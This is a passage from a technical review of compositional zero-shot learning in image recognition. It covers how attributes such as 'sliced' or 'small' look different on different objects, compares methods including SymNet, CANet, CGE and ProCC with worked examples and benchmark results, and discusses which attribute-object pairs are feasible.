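Contextual dependence means that an attribute such as "wet" or "sliced" looks different on different objects. A wet dog has dark, clumped fur, while a wet road shines and reflects the lights above it. A classifier with no information about the object could not use it as a shortcut for judging the attribute, but it would still make many mistakes because of this variation.

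### Three meanings of "dependence"

When papers in this field say that attributes and objects depend on each other, they can mean that the labels pair some of them unusually often, that the object changes how the attribute looks, or that some pairs are impossible. Imagine a dataset in which most taxis are yellow, half of the planes and half of the cats are small, and there are some bridges and some ripe fruit:

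| Pair | Unusually common in the labels? | Does the object change the attribute's look? | Can the pair exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow taxi | yes | hardly, since yellow paint looks much the same on a van | yes |
| small plane | no | yes, since it looks nothing like a small cat | yes |
| ripe bridge | no | there is no image to compare | no |

Adding photographs of taxis in other colours to the collection would remove the link between "yellow" and "taxi". But no change to the collection would make "small" look the same on a plane as on a cat, or make "ripe bridge" a possible pair. The three meanings overlap at one point, because an impossible pair is always missing from the labels, although a missing pair may be possible.

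Wu, Lai and colleagues (2025) separate two of these meanings in *A Conditional Probability Framework for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, which presents a method that uses the object to help predict the attribute. Their example of a semantic constraint is that "striped" suits zebras and shirts but not the sky, and their example of a contextual dependency is that "young" looks different on a tree than on a dog. The survey *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* also treats the frequent pairing of "red" with "tomato" as a separate problem from how differently "small" looks in planes and cats.

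Confusing co-occurrence with contextual dependence can lead to the wrong fix. A penalty that forces the features for "wet" to be identical on dogs and roads weakens the co-occurrence shortcut, but it also discards the differences between wet fur and wet asphalt. This loss may explain why Zhang, Liang and colleagues got poorer results with heavy masking.

### Red wine and red tomatoes

*From Red Wine to Red Tomato* (2017) made contextual dependence a central problem of the field. Misra, Gupta and Hebert pointed out that a classifier for "red" in wine differs greatly from one for "red" in tomatoes or cars. Wine is dark and lets light through, while a tomato is bright and glossy. They also noted that a small elephant is much larger than a small snake.

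The object changes the look of some attributes more than others. Red paint looks almost the same on a car and a door. Slicing exposes the inside of an object, so a sliced tomato shows wet flesh and seeds while sliced bread shows dry crumb, although both have flat cut faces. Ripe objects have less in common, as a ripe lemon is yellow and a ripe coffee cherry is red. "Small" has no look of its own, because it means small relative to other objects of the same kind. Recognising a small plane therefore takes some knowledge of how big planes usually are, and something in the image to give the scale, since a light aircraft and an airliner can fill the same number of pixels.

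Misra and colleagues composed classifiers to let the object influence the attribute. They first trained a linear classifier (a list of 1,024 weights) for each attribute and each object. A small network then took the weights for, say, "large" and "elephant" and produced the weights of a new classifier for "large elephant". It learned to do this from images of seen pairs and could then produce classifiers for unseen ones. Because both lists go into the network, the weights for "large" can affect the new classifier differently for each object.

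On MIT-States, with 700 unseen pairs as the only candidates, this method recognised 13.1% of images. Multiplying the outputs of separate attribute and object classifiers, which ignores context, gave 9.8%. The attributes with the largest gains included "small", "huge", "old", "young", "molten" and "mashed", which one would expect to depend on the object.

However, the advantage didn't last when Nagarajan and Grauman (2018), in *Attributes as Operators*, reimplemented the method and gave every method the same, more modern image features. A product of two separate neural classifiers then recognised 13.9% of images, against 12.5% for the composed classifiers. With seen pairs added to the candidates, the figures were 2.8% and 3.1%. These experiments therefore leave open whether modelling context helps much.

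### Two effects and an interaction

A decomposition from statistics makes the idea of contextual dependence exact. Let f(a, o) be the average feature vector of images that show attribute a on object o. Then

f(a, o) = μ + α(a) + β(o) + γ(a, o)

Here μ is the average over all pairs. The attribute effect α(a) is the average over all pairs with attribute a, minus μ, and the object effect β(o) is the average over all pairs with object o, minus μ. The interaction γ(a, o) is what remains after subtracting μ and both effects. If "wet" shifted the features of every object by the same amount, its interactions would all be zero.

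Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, show that such a decomposition always exists and is unique, for any number of factors. Writing a pair this way therefore assumes nothing about images, but many methods go on to assume that the interactions are small enough to ignore.

The assumption is tempting because there are so many interactions. With the 115 attributes and 245 objects of MIT-States, the average and the two kinds of effect make up 1 + 114 + 244 = 359 independent vectors, since the effects of each kind must sum to zero. The interactions add another 114 × 244 = 27,816. Only 1,262 pairs have training images, so no method can measure every interaction separately. A method has to ignore the interactions or assume that they follow some pattern.

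### The analogy rule

If the interactions are zero, three seen pairs are enough to work out a fourth. To estimate sliced bread, take sliced tomato, subtract fresh tomato and add fresh bread:

f(sliced, tomato) − f(fresh, tomato) + f(fresh, bread)
= μ + α(sliced) + β(bread) + γ(sliced, tomato) − γ(fresh, tomato) + γ(fresh, bread)

The subtraction cancels the effect of "tomato", and the addition cancels the effect of "fresh" and brings in that of "bread". With no interactions, what remains is exactly f(sliced, bread). Otherwise, subtracting the true vector gives the error:

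error = γ(sliced, tomato) − γ(fresh, tomato) + γ(fresh, bread) − γ(sliced, bread)

Take invented features with two numbers, the first for gloss and the second for visible cut edges:

| | tomato | bread |
|---|---|---|
| **fresh** | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| **sliced** | (6, 3) | (2, 3), unseen |

For sliced bread, the rule gives (6, 3) − (3, 1) + (1, 1) = (4, 3). The value for cut edges is right, but the gloss should be 2, not 4, because slicing exposes wet flesh in a tomato and dry crumb in bread.

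The decomposition shows where the error comes from. The average of the four true vectors is μ = (3, 2). Adding the effect of "sliced", (1, 1), and the effect of "bread", (−1.5, 0), to this average gives a prediction of (2.5, 3) for sliced bread. The true value is (2, 3), so the interaction is (−0.5, 0). The interaction is the same for fresh tomato and is (0.5, 0) for the other two pairs. In the error formula, the four interactions add up to (2, 0), so the error is four times as large as each of them.

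An error of this size can change the answer. An image of sliced bread at (2, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the estimate (4, 3) but 0.98 with fresh bread at (1, 1), so the program would call it fresh bread.

Averaging over many analogies helps only in part. Liu and colleagues' Shift by Analogy method uses this rule and averages the estimates from every source object and reference attribute that the seen pairs allow. One such estimate of sliced bread is sliced pizza minus frozen pizza plus frozen bread. The interactions of these other pairs tend to cancel if they point in different directions. But averaging cannot supply γ(sliced, bread), the part of the look specific to sliced bread, because every estimate lacks it.

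### How large are the interactions?

The interaction between an attribute and an object is a property of the encoder's features, so it can be small even when the pixels differ greatly. For example, wetness might shift a good encoder's features in much the same way for fur as for asphalt. Whether real encoders behave this way has to be tested experimentally.

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's text encoder to embed the names of all 28,175 possible pairs in MIT-States. They then replaced each embedding with the sum of one attribute vector and one object vector, both calculated by averaging. This removes every interaction between attribute and object, and reduces the number of vectors to 360. Without further training, CLIP's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 11.5% on MIT-States but fell from 12.4% to 10.8% on UT-Zappos.

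One reason removing information can help is that some interactions in text concern language more than appearance. For example, the words "green house" suggest a greenhouse, but when Trager and colleagues added separate vectors for "green" and "house", an image generator produced houses that were green. They also proved that the additive version gives the same prediction as the original whenever the best attribute for an image doesn't depend on the object it is paired with, and vice versa. An interaction therefore matters only if it is large enough to change which answer ranks first.

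*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) starts from three formal requirements for recognising unseen combinations and derives that an image embedding must be a sum of one component per concept, with the components of different concepts at right angles. The image encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINO have this structure only partly. Embeddings closer to it did better on unseen combinations, though this correlation alone doesn't prove that the structure was the cause.

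Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, went further and used no vectors for pairs. They averaged the embeddings of all training images with a given attribute, did the same for each object, and scored a new image against the two averages separately. They report that this is enough to recognise unseen pairs, even with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. They compare their method with an earlier one that adds the two vectors before scoring. In a flat space with a plain dot product, the two methods would rank the answers identically, because u · (v + w) = u · v + u · w. Both omit the interaction between attribute and object, so the comparison can't show how much that interaction matters.

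Liu and colleagues tested how closely three kinds of vector match real photographs of 400 unseen pairs in MIT-States. They compared each vector with the average embedding of the pair's test images. Cosine similarity was 0.29 for CLIP's text embedding of the pair and 0.54 for a vector built by analogy, which for sliced bread would carry over the effect of slicing from other foods. A vector built only from the object's other states, such as fresh and frozen bread, reached 0.55. The last two vectors include a learned correction, so this does not test the analogy rule alone. Still, the object's other states were at least as useful as the analogy.

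### Attributes as operators

Another way to deal with interactions is to give them a pattern simple enough to learn. Nagarajan and Grauman represent each object as a vector of 300 numbers, initially a word embedding, and each attribute as a matrix that acts on it:

f(a, o) = M(a) · o

They reason that "dog" brings a typical image to mind without an attribute, whereas "fluffy" has no typical image without an object. An attribute is therefore better described by how it changes objects. Since the matrix multiplies the object vector, the change it makes depends on the object.

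In the sliced bread example, a matrix that doubles gloss and triples cut edges gives the right sliced vector for both foods. It takes fresh tomato from (3, 1) to (6, 3) and fresh bread from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The analogy rule failed because it added the same amount of gloss to bread as to tomato.

The right matrix is hard to learn because the tomato example fits more than one. A matrix whose rows are (2, 0) and (1, 0) also takes the tomato from (3, 1) to (6, 3), but it takes fresh bread to (2, 1), which has too few cut edges. In 300 dimensions, each matrix has 90,000 entries. An attribute in MIT-States has training images with about 11 objects on average, and these provide at most 11 × 300 = 3,300 constraints. The rest of the matrix depends on extra training rules and on the starting point, a matrix that leaves every object unchanged.

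Nagarajan and Grauman added a requirement that simple classifiers be able to recover both the attribute and the object from the composed vector. They also added three rules about how attributes behave:

| Rule | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse: undo "sliced" on an image's vector, then apply "ripe", and the result should be closer to "ripe banana" than to "sliced banana" | Every attribute is reversible | Mashing destroys the shape of a potato, so the mash doesn't determine what the potato looked like |
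| Commutation: "sliced" then "ripe" equals "ripe" then "sliced" | The order of changes is irrelevant | A cup painted and then broken has bare edges, while one broken and then painted doesn't |
| Antonyms: "sharp" then "blunt" gives back the plain object | Opposites cancel | Ripening and its opposite involve different colour changes |

The antonym rule also has a logical problem. Blunting a sharp knife produces a blunt knife, not a knife of no particular sharpness.

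The experiments support some of these doubts. On MIT-States with seen and unseen candidates together, requiring the model to recover both primitives raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 2.1% to 9.5%. Commutation raised it further to 10.8%, while antonyms lowered it to 8.8%. Nagarajan and Grauman themselves suggest that "ripe" may not be the visual inverse of "unripe". But with only unseen candidates, the recovery requirement lowered accuracy from 14.2% to 10.3%, so most of its benefit came from reducing the preference for seen pairs.

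### SymNet: adding and removing attributes

A matrix can also change an object that already has the attribute. Applying the example matrix to a tomato that is already sliced gives (12, 9), as if the tomato's glossiness had doubled again. In *Symmetry and Group in Attribute-Object Compositions*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) based their method, SymNet, on the opposite principle, which they call symmetry. Adding "peeled" to a peeled apple should change nothing, and neither should removing "peeled" from an apple that isn't peeled.

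SymNet replaces the matrices with two neural networks that work on the features of an image. One adds an attribute and the other removes it, with the attribute's word embedding as a second input. Li and colleagues also object that matrices give "red" and "broken" the same capacity, although breaking changes an object in more complicated ways. The networks learn under these rules, several of which come from group theory, the mathematics of reversible transformations:

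| Rule | If the object has the attribute | If the object lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Adding it changes nothing | Removing it changes nothing |
| Closure | Adding then removing it equals removing it | Removing then adding it equals adding it |
| Invertibility | Removing then adding it restores the original | Adding then removing it restores the original |

A further rule, commutativity, requires that adding one attribute and removing another give the same result in either order.

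These transformations can't form a true group. In a group, only the identity, which changes nothing, has the same effect applied twice as applied once. So if adding "peeled" twice is the same as adding it once, adding it would have to leave even an unpeeled apple unchanged. SymNet avoids the contradiction by restricting each rule either to objects that have the attribute or to objects that lack it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they follow group theory loosely, and they omit associativity, one of the group axioms.

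To recognise an attribute, SymNet measures how far each transformation moves the image's features x:

d(a) = ‖x − remove(x, a)‖ − ‖x − add(x, a)‖

Suppose that for a photograph of a peeled apple, adding "peeled" moves the features by 0.2 and removing it moves them by 1.1. Then d, the second distance minus the first, is 0.9, which favours "peeled". If adding "sliced" moves them by 1.0 and removing it by 0.3, d is −0.7, which counts against "sliced". The method therefore does not need to assume that "peeled" looks the same on every object.

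With only unseen pairs as candidates, SymNet recognised 19.9% of images in MIT-States. Accuracy fell to 18.3% without the symmetry rule, to 16.9% without the other three rules, and to 10.3% without ordinary training to classify attributes and objects, so the rules helped, but less than that training did. Under the full bias sweep, SymNet had an AUC of 3.0 on MIT-States, barely above the 2.9 of Purushwalkam and colleagues' modular networks. Attributes as operators had 1.6 and the composed classifiers of Misra and colleagues had 2.4, so modelling more explicitly how attributes change objects did not reliably improve recognition.

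SymNet's rules suit reversible attributes that are either present or absent. Peeling comes in degrees, and Li and colleagues left half-peeled objects to future work. "Small" is harder, since removing it from a small cat might give an average-sized cat or a large one. Removing "mashed" from a potato requires the network to generate a plausible shape.

Having one label per image also causes trouble, because the symmetry rule treats any attribute other than the labelled one as absent. A photograph labelled "wet cat" may also show a small cat, and the network would then learn that removing "small" from it changes nothing. A follow-up paper, *Learning Single/Multi-Attribute of Object with Symmetry and Group* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), extends the method to objects with several attributes and accounts for correlations between them. MIT-States can't provide the training data for that version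 because it has only one attribute label per image.

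## Scoring a pair: separately, in sequence or as a whole

A compatibility score measures how well an attribute-object pair fits an image. Naeem and colleagues write it as a function f(x, a, o) of the image x, the attribute a and the object o. A feasibility score depends only on the attribute and the object, so a given pair has the same score for every image.

The two scores can disagree in either direction. "Wet dog" is feasible, but it should have low compatibility with a photograph of a dry dog. "Ripe bridge" isn't feasible, but it might have fairly high compatibility with a photograph of a bright orange bridge, because the colour resembles that of ripe fruit.

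There are three main ways to compute compatibility:

- **Separately.** One classifier estimates the attribute, another estimates the object, and the program multiplies their probabilities: f = p(a | x) · p(o | x).
- **In sequence.** The program recognises the object and then judges the attribute in the light of it: f = p(o | x) · p(a | o, x).
- **As a whole.** The program turns the name of the pair into one embedding and compares it with the embedding of the image: f = F(x) · G(a, o).

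The formula for scoring in sequence is exact, because any joint probability splits in this way. The product of separate probabilities is an approximation, exact only if knowing the object in a given image would not change the estimate of the attribute. This holds when the object is obvious, so the two formulas differ mainly on photographs where the object is in doubt.

### One photograph under each rule

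Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Conditional Attributes for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, describe a photograph labelled "light sheep" that their program took for an elephant. They put this down to the training set, which had hardly any sheep lying down. Suppose that the following invented probabilities are the best possible estimates for such a photograph:

| | light | wrinkled | total |
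|---|---|---|---|
| **elephant** | 0.165 | 0.385 | 0.55 |
| **sheep** | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| **total** | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1 |

Separate classifiers give only the table's totals for each attribute and each object. Multiplying these totals gives 0.31 for "light elephant" and 0.26 for "light sheep", so the program predicts "light elephant", which has the right attribute but the wrong object. The table gives that pair a probability of only 0.165.

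Scoring in sequence gives the right answer if the program calculates the attribute probabilities for each object. It then recovers the whole table, in which "light sheep" has the highest probability, 0.405. But a program that first picks the most probable object will choose "elephant". For an elephant, "wrinkled" has a probability of 70% and "light" only 30%, so the program answers "wrinkled elephant". Choosing the wrong object has made it choose the wrong attribute too, although the separate classifier got the attribute right.

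An ideal whole-pair score would also rank the pairs as in the table, but the program has to learn its scores from seen pairs. If "wrinkled elephant" is seen and "light sheep" is not, their cosine similarities might be 0.29 and 0.27, and the program would answer "wrinkled elephant" unless the calibration bias was above 0.02.

### Separating the features: OADis

Multiplying the outputs of an attribute classifier and an object classifier doesn't ensure that each has learned its own primitive. Saini, Pham and Shrivastava (2022), in *Disentangling Visual Embeddings for Attributes and Objects*, try to separate attributes from objects by comparing photographs. Their method, OADis, trains on three photographs at a time, for instance of a peeled apple, a peeled orange and a sliced apple.

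1. A pretrained network describes each photograph as a grid of 49 cells, with one vector per cell.
2. The method computes the cosine similarity between every cell of the peeled apple and every cell of the peeled orange.
3. A softmax turns these similarities into weights, which are high for cells that resemble something in the other photograph. The weighted sum of the cells becomes the feature for "peeled", since that is what the labels have in common.
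4. The method reverses the sign of the similarities and repeats the calculation. Cells of the orange that resemble nothing in the apple now get high weights, and their sum becomes the feature for "orange".
5. The two apples go through the same steps. What they share becomes "apple", and what sets the second one apart becomes "sliced".
6. The method joins "peeled" to "apple", which rebuilds a pair it has just seen, and "sliced" to "orange", which none of the three photographs shows. Training moves each of these features towards the embedding of its name.

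An example with two cells per photograph shows how the weights arise. Suppose the apple's cells show bare flesh and stalk, and the orange's show bare flesh and segments. The two flesh cells have a similarity of 0.9, and all other combinations have 0.1. After the similarities are multiplied by 5 and put through a softmax, 98% of the apple flesh cell's weight goes to the orange's flesh cell, while the stalk cell's weight is split equally between the orange's two cells. In total, the orange's flesh cell has a weight of 1.48 and its segment cell 0.52. Reversing the signs of the similarities swaps these totals.

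The method cannot distinguish a shared attribute from anything else that two photographs share. If both show peeled fruit on a white plate, the method can learn the plate as part of "peeled". Saini and colleagues also acknowledge that an attribute is an aspect of an object and often has no region of its own.

Despite its name, OADis makes predictions with an embedding of the whole pair and uses separate attribute and object features only to improve training. The network that embeds the pair's name has an extra connection that lets the object influence the attribute, because a ruffled bag looks different from a ruffled flower. On MIT-States, replacing that network with a plain linear layer lowered the AUC from 5.9 to 5.0, while removing all the training on separated and recombined features lowered it only to 5.4. Saini and colleagues report that a different random start can change the AUC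 by 0.2 to 0.4, and they ran these comparisons from a single start, so the benefit of separation is barely larger than the noise.

*KG-SP* (2022) still scores the attribute and the object separately at prediction, but uses a multi-layer network for each, where earlier versions used linear classifiers on the same features. It acknowledges that independent prediction may not work well in the standard closed-world test, but argues that it is crucial in the open world, where there are too many pairs to score as wholes. For MIT-States, separate classifiers need only 360 outputs, one for each attribute and object, while whole-pair scoring must rank every possible pair.

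### Object first, then attribute

CANet, the method of Wang and colleagues, commits to one object before it judges the attribute:

1. It compares the image with the word embeddings of all objects and keeps the best match, o*.
2. A small network combines the word embedding of o* with the image features.
3. A second network turns the result into a list of multipliers, λ, which adjust the embedding of every attribute: e(a) = (v(a)W + b) ⊙ λ. Here v(a) is the attribute's word embedding, W and b are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
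4. The program compares the image with these adjusted embeddings.

"Wet" therefore has one embedding when the program has recognised an apple and another when it has recognised a cat. The final score mixes the result with a whole-pair score:

f = (1 − α) · p(pair | x) + α · p(a | o*, x) · p(o | x)

The attribute factor uses o* even when the candidate pair contains a different object. In the sheep example, every candidate would get the attribute probabilities of an elephant. "Light sheep" would score 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.14 on the second term, the lowest of the four pairs, and could rank first only if its whole-pair score were high enough. Wang and colleagues found the highest AUC at α = 0.5 on UT-Zappos, 0.3 on C-GQA and 0.1 on MIT-States, so the whole-pair term had at least half of the weight on every dataset.

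They also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | UT-Zappos AUC | C-GQA AUC | C-GQA attribute accuracy | C-GQA object accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CANet | 33.1 | 3.3 | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| Attribute embeddings not adjusted | 31.7 | 3.1 | 14.8% | 27.8% |
| Adjusted for the object's name but not the image | 30.1 | 2.9 | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| No training on separate attributes and objects | 31.7 | 3.0 | 10.8% | 30.6% |
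| No training on whole pairs | 28.3 | 2.6 | 14.8% | 17.1% |

Adjusting the attribute embeddings helps, but the net gain on pairs is small on C-GQA, where attribute accuracy rises by 2.7 points and object accuracy falls by 5.5. Adjusting them using only the object's name is worse than not adjusting them. The name carries no information about how the particular cat in the image looks when wet, and it may be wrong.

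The conditional probability framework of Wu and colleagues does not commit to a single object. It uses a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each patch and one for the whole image.

1. **Text-guided object features.** The method compares the whole-image vector with the text embeddings of all objects and averages those embeddings, weighted by how well they match. For the doubtful sheep, both "sheep" and "elephant" would contribute. The averaged text vector then picks out the patches that match it, and the method adds these to the whole-image vector. The result is the object feature, v(o).
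2. **Cross-attention to attributes.** The object feature in turn selects patches for judging the attribute: v(a) = softmax(v(o) · Vᵀ / √D) · V. V holds the patch vectors and D is their length. These patch vectors come from earlier layers of the network, which keep more fine detail such as texture.
3. **Joint loss.** Training minimises L = L(pair) + 0.6 · L(attribute) + 0.4 · L(object), where each term is a cross-entropy loss. The three parts therefore learn together.

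At prediction, the program adds the probabilities of the pair, the attribute and the object. Wu and colleagues chose addition because products of small probabilities can shrink towards zero, but addition departs from the formula that gives the method its name. Suppose one candidate has an object probability of 0.9 and an attribute probability of 0.02, and another has 0.4 for both. The second candidate scores higher with multiplication, by 0.16 to 0.018, while the first scores higher with addition, by 0.92 to 0.80. As in CANet, the program computes one list of attribute probabilities per image, so only the pair term can reflect that an attribute suits one candidate object better than another.

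Their tests on C-GQA show which parts matter:

| Version | AUC, closed world | AUC, open world |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.2 | 2.10 |
| Without text guidance for the object | 7.6 | 1.79 |
| Without text guidance or object-guided attributes | 6.9 | 1.69 |
| Object names select the attribute patches | 7.7 | 1.90 |
| Attribute names select the attribute patches | 7.6 | 1.83 |
| Plain average of patches for the attribute | 7.1 | 1.79 |
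| Features from the last layer only | 6.7 | 1.58 |

The object's visual features help the program more than the object's name does, which agrees with the CANet results. But the largest drop in performance in the table comes from removing the earlier layers' features. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from better visual detail, which a program with separate classifiers could also use.

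### A graph of pairs: CGE

A whole-pair score needs an embedding for every pair, including pairs without training images. The simplest choice is to average the word embeddings of the attribute and the object. Naeem and colleagues' method, CGE (Compositional Graph Embedding), refines this average with a graph whose nodes are all the attributes, objects and candidate pairs. For the pair "old dog", the graph connects "old", "dog" and "old dog" to one another. Each node is also connected to itself.

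The nodes start with word embeddings. In each layer of the network, every node takes the average of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies it by a learned matrix Θ and sets negative values to zero:

H′ = ReLU(D⁻¹LHΘ)

H holds the current vectors, L records the connections, and D⁻¹ divides by the number of connections to give an average.

A small graph shows how this works when "old dog" is unseen. Each node holds one number, and Θ is left out. The primitives start at old = 2, dog = 6, cute = 4 and car = 0. Each pair starts at the average of its primitives, so old dog = 4, cute dog = 5 and old car = 1.

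- **After one layer,** "old" is the average of itself, dog, car, old dog and old car, or 2.6. "Dog" is the average of itself, old, cute, old dog and cute dog, or 4.2. "Old dog" is still 4.
- **After two layers,** "old dog" is the average of 2.6, 4.2 and 4, or 3.6. It now reflects "cute dog" and "old car", although it has no direct connection to either.

The photographs of cute dogs and old cars affect the graph's vectors only through Θ, which training adjusts until the vectors for these seen pairs match their images. Since all nodes share Θ, the vector for "old dog" changes as well.

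On the validation images of MIT-States, plain averages of word embeddings had an AUC of 5.9. Connecting pairs with their primitives in a graph raised it to 8.1, and connecting attributes directly with objects raised it to 8.6. Adding a hierarchy of object types from WordNet lowered it to 7.9. Using more than two layers also made results worse, because repeated averaging makes all the nodes alike. Retraining the image encoder also helped CGE, raising its AUC on the test images from 5.1 to 6.5.

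The closed-world graph has an advantage because it contains the unseen candidate pairs during training. The model can learn from the line between "old" and "dog" that old dogs are a possible answer. In the open world, every attribute has a line to every object, so the lines no longer carry this information. *Learning Graph Embeddings for Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* attributes CGE's poor open-world results to these noisy connections, and its own method, Co-CGE, weights them by feasibility.

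### Linked classifiers: ProCC

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *ProCC*, start from two separate classifiers and let them exchange information. Each has three layers. After each of the first two, a small module uses the object classifier's features to rescale the attribute classifier's features:

attribute features′ = attribute features × softmax(Conv(object features)) + attribute features

Conv is a convolution, a learned weighted sum over neighbouring entries in the list. The final added term keeps the original features, so the object can adjust them without replacing them. A corresponding module works from attribute to object.

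Training goes from easy to hard, starting with the object classifier, then the attribute classifier with help from the object features, and finally both together. Huo and colleagues mapped the image regions that the attribute classifier relied on. With the modules in place, the classifier used the size of a dog's head to label it "tiny" and the black spots on a banana's skin to label it "ripe".

In a later account of the method, *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) calls this exchange "cross-primitive compatibility". "Compatibility" here means that the attribute and the object suit each other, which is closer to feasibility than to the fit between a pair and an image. ProCC still scores a pair by multiplying the attribute's probability by the object's. In the open world it therefore always predicts the most probable attribute and the most probable object, and one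 can influence the other only earlier, through the features.

### The argument over separation

*Semantically Guided Dynamic Visual Prototype Refinement for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, a 2025 paper on visual prototypes, divides the field into methods that learn a joint representation of the pair and methods that disentangle it. The case for disentangling has four steps:

1. In training, the object often predicts the attribute.
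2. A program that uses the object to judge the attribute can learn this prediction as a shortcut.
3. The shortcut fails on unseen pairs.
4. The program should therefore judge the attribute without the object.

Atzmon and colleagues' causal model, which penalises dependence, is the most developed version of this argument. Naeem and colleagues reply that "sliced" looks so different on an apple and on bread that an attribute classifier can't ignore the object. Wu and colleagues add that one image may show several attributes, such as "blue" and "striped", and that the program needs to know the object to choose among them. Both groups leave the first three steps of the argument unchallenged and object to what the fourth would discard.

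Separate classifiers also have a problem at the fourth step: both receive the same image, so information about the object can still reach the attribute classifier. In Atzmon and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, such classifiers did badly on unseen pairs without the penalties on dependence, so separating the outputs does little on its own to prevent shortcuts.

The case for joint scoring also depends on a doubtful step:

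1. An attribute looks different on different objects.
2. Knowing the object therefore helps in judging the attribute.
3. What a program learns about this from seen pairs also holds for unseen pairs.

The third step is the weak one, because a program that has seen "sliced" on only three foods may memorise those three pairs instead of learning how slicing changes food. The survey *Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* similarly argues that early methods that treated each pair as a single unit tend to overfit the seen pairs. Defenders of joint scoring can answer that a graph limits such memorising because all pairs share the same weights. The rise from 5.9 to 8.6 in CGE's tests supports them, at least in the closed world.

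Open-world results are less favourable. Huo and colleagues compared methods using the same kind of pretrained image encoder, without retraining it:

| Open-world AUC | MIT-States | C-GQA | UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of separate classifiers | 0.7 | 0.33 | 19.7 |
| CGE | 0.7 | 0.30 | 21.5 |
| ProCC | 1.6 | 0.54 | 23.6 |

On the two large datasets, CGE did no better than a simple product, which supports the argument in *KG-SP* that separate prediction remains effective when the list of candidates is very long. ProCC outperformed both by adding context to separate classifiers.

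Without the modules that link its classifiers, ProCC had an AUC of 0.8 on MIT-States and 0.40 on C-GQA. As a control, *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* reports a version in which each classifier rescaled its own features instead of the other's. That version reached only 0.9 and 0.41, so the gain comes from the exchange between attribute and object, not from the added modules.

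The exchange may still teach the program some of the training pairings. In a harder test, each training photograph had a label for its attribute or its object but not both, and there was no calibration bias. On C-GQA the modules raised seen accuracy from 17.4% to 24.1% and unseen accuracy from 0.5% to 1.1%. A program that had learned only the pairings should have become worse on unseen pairs, and this one improved. But its accuracy rose by many more percentage points on seen pairs, as one would expect if it had also learned some pairings. Counting how often its wrong answers were common training pairs, as Ahn and colleagues did for video, would help to separate the two effects.

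Tests of CANet favour keeping both kinds of score. Removing training on whole pairs lowered AUC the most, and removing training on separate primitives lowered it less, but the full method beat both reduced versions on both datasets.

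## Feasibility: which pairs are possible at all

A compatibility score ranks only the pairs on the candidate list. In the open-world setting, that list includes pairs such as "ripe dog" and "rusty pie", which could outscore the right answer for any photograph. A feasibility prior uses knowledge about which pairs are plausible to remove implausible ones from the list or lower their scores.

### What the longer list costs

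In 2021, Mancini and colleagues tested existing methods on all 28,175 pairs of MIT-States, and accuracy on unseen pairs fell sharply. LabelEmbed+, which merges the word embeddings of attribute and object in a small network, fell from 20.1% to 2.5%. SymNet fell from 25.2% to 7.0%, and the modular networks of Purushwalkam and colleagues fell from 20.1% to 0.9%.

Methods are now far more accurate in both settings, but on the two large datasets they still lose most of their AUC when the list grows. These are the November 2026 results of Liu and colleagues for Shift by Analogy, with the candidate counts and the last row calculated from their figures:

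| | MIT-States | C-GQA | UT-Zappos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen candidates, closed world | 400 | 923 | 18 |
| Unseen candidates, open world | 26,913 | 272,770 | 109 |
| U, closed world | 55.4% | 42.8% | 77.8% |
| U, open world | 20.7% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| AUC, closed world | 24.3 | 17.3 | 45.5 |
| AUC, open world | 8.3 | 4.4 | 35.4 |
| Share of AUC kept | 34% | 25% | 78% |

The open-world results already include a feasibility filter, so the drop would probably be larger without one. This method is not unusually fragile, since the best open-world AUC on MIT-States in the paper's main comparison was 8.7.

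The longer list leaves best seen accuracy (S) unchanged, but at a bias usable in practice, the model misclassifies some photographs of seen pairs as distractors. At the bias with the best harmonic mean on MIT-States, seen accuracy falls from 38.2% in the closed world to 29.3% in the open world, and unseen accuracy falls from 44.2% to 16.6%.

UT-Zappos loses least because it has only 192 possible pairs, and 60% of them have images in the dataset. Its list of unseen candidates grows sixfold, compared with 67-fold on MIT-States and almost 300-fold on C-GQA. But each added distractor does more harm on average. Adding 91 distractors on UT-Zappos lowers unseen accuracy by 16 points, while adding 26,513 on MIT-States, before filtering, lowers it by 35. The UT-Zappos distractors are more plausible, since a shoe in the wrong kind of leather is easier to mistake for the right answer than a pair like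 "ripe dog".

### Four meanings of "infeasible"

Papers call a pair infeasible for reasons that have little to do with one another:

- **Contradictory.** The meanings of the words exclude the pair, as with a square circle.
- **Physically impossible.** The description makes sense, but nature doesn't allow it. Molten wood is an example, since heated wood chars and burns instead of melting.
- **Real but rare.** The pair exists, but few people have seen or photographed it.
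- **Unlabelled.** No image in the dataset has this pair as its label, for whatever reason.

The borders between these are not always clear. *Feasibility with Language Models for Open-World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Kim, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) calls "wet fire" nonsensical. If "wet" means soaked or covered in liquid, the pair is close to a contradiction, because flames are hot gas. But someone could reasonably give that label to a photograph of petrol burning on a flooded road.

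"Ripe dog" is a standard example of an infeasible pair, which both Mancini and colleagues and *KG-SP* use. It seems contradictory more than physically impossible, because it's hard to say what a dog would have to do to ripen. (In colloquial English a smelly dog is ripe, but that doesn't show in a photograph.)

Mancini and colleagues list "hairy tomato" beside "pureed dog" as a distractor, but the pair is real, though rare. "Hairy tomato" is the common name of a wild species from Ecuador and Peru, and a related species on the Galápagos Islands has hairy fruit. A program that rules out the pair will work well in a supermarket but will fail to recognise hairy tomatoes in a seed bank.

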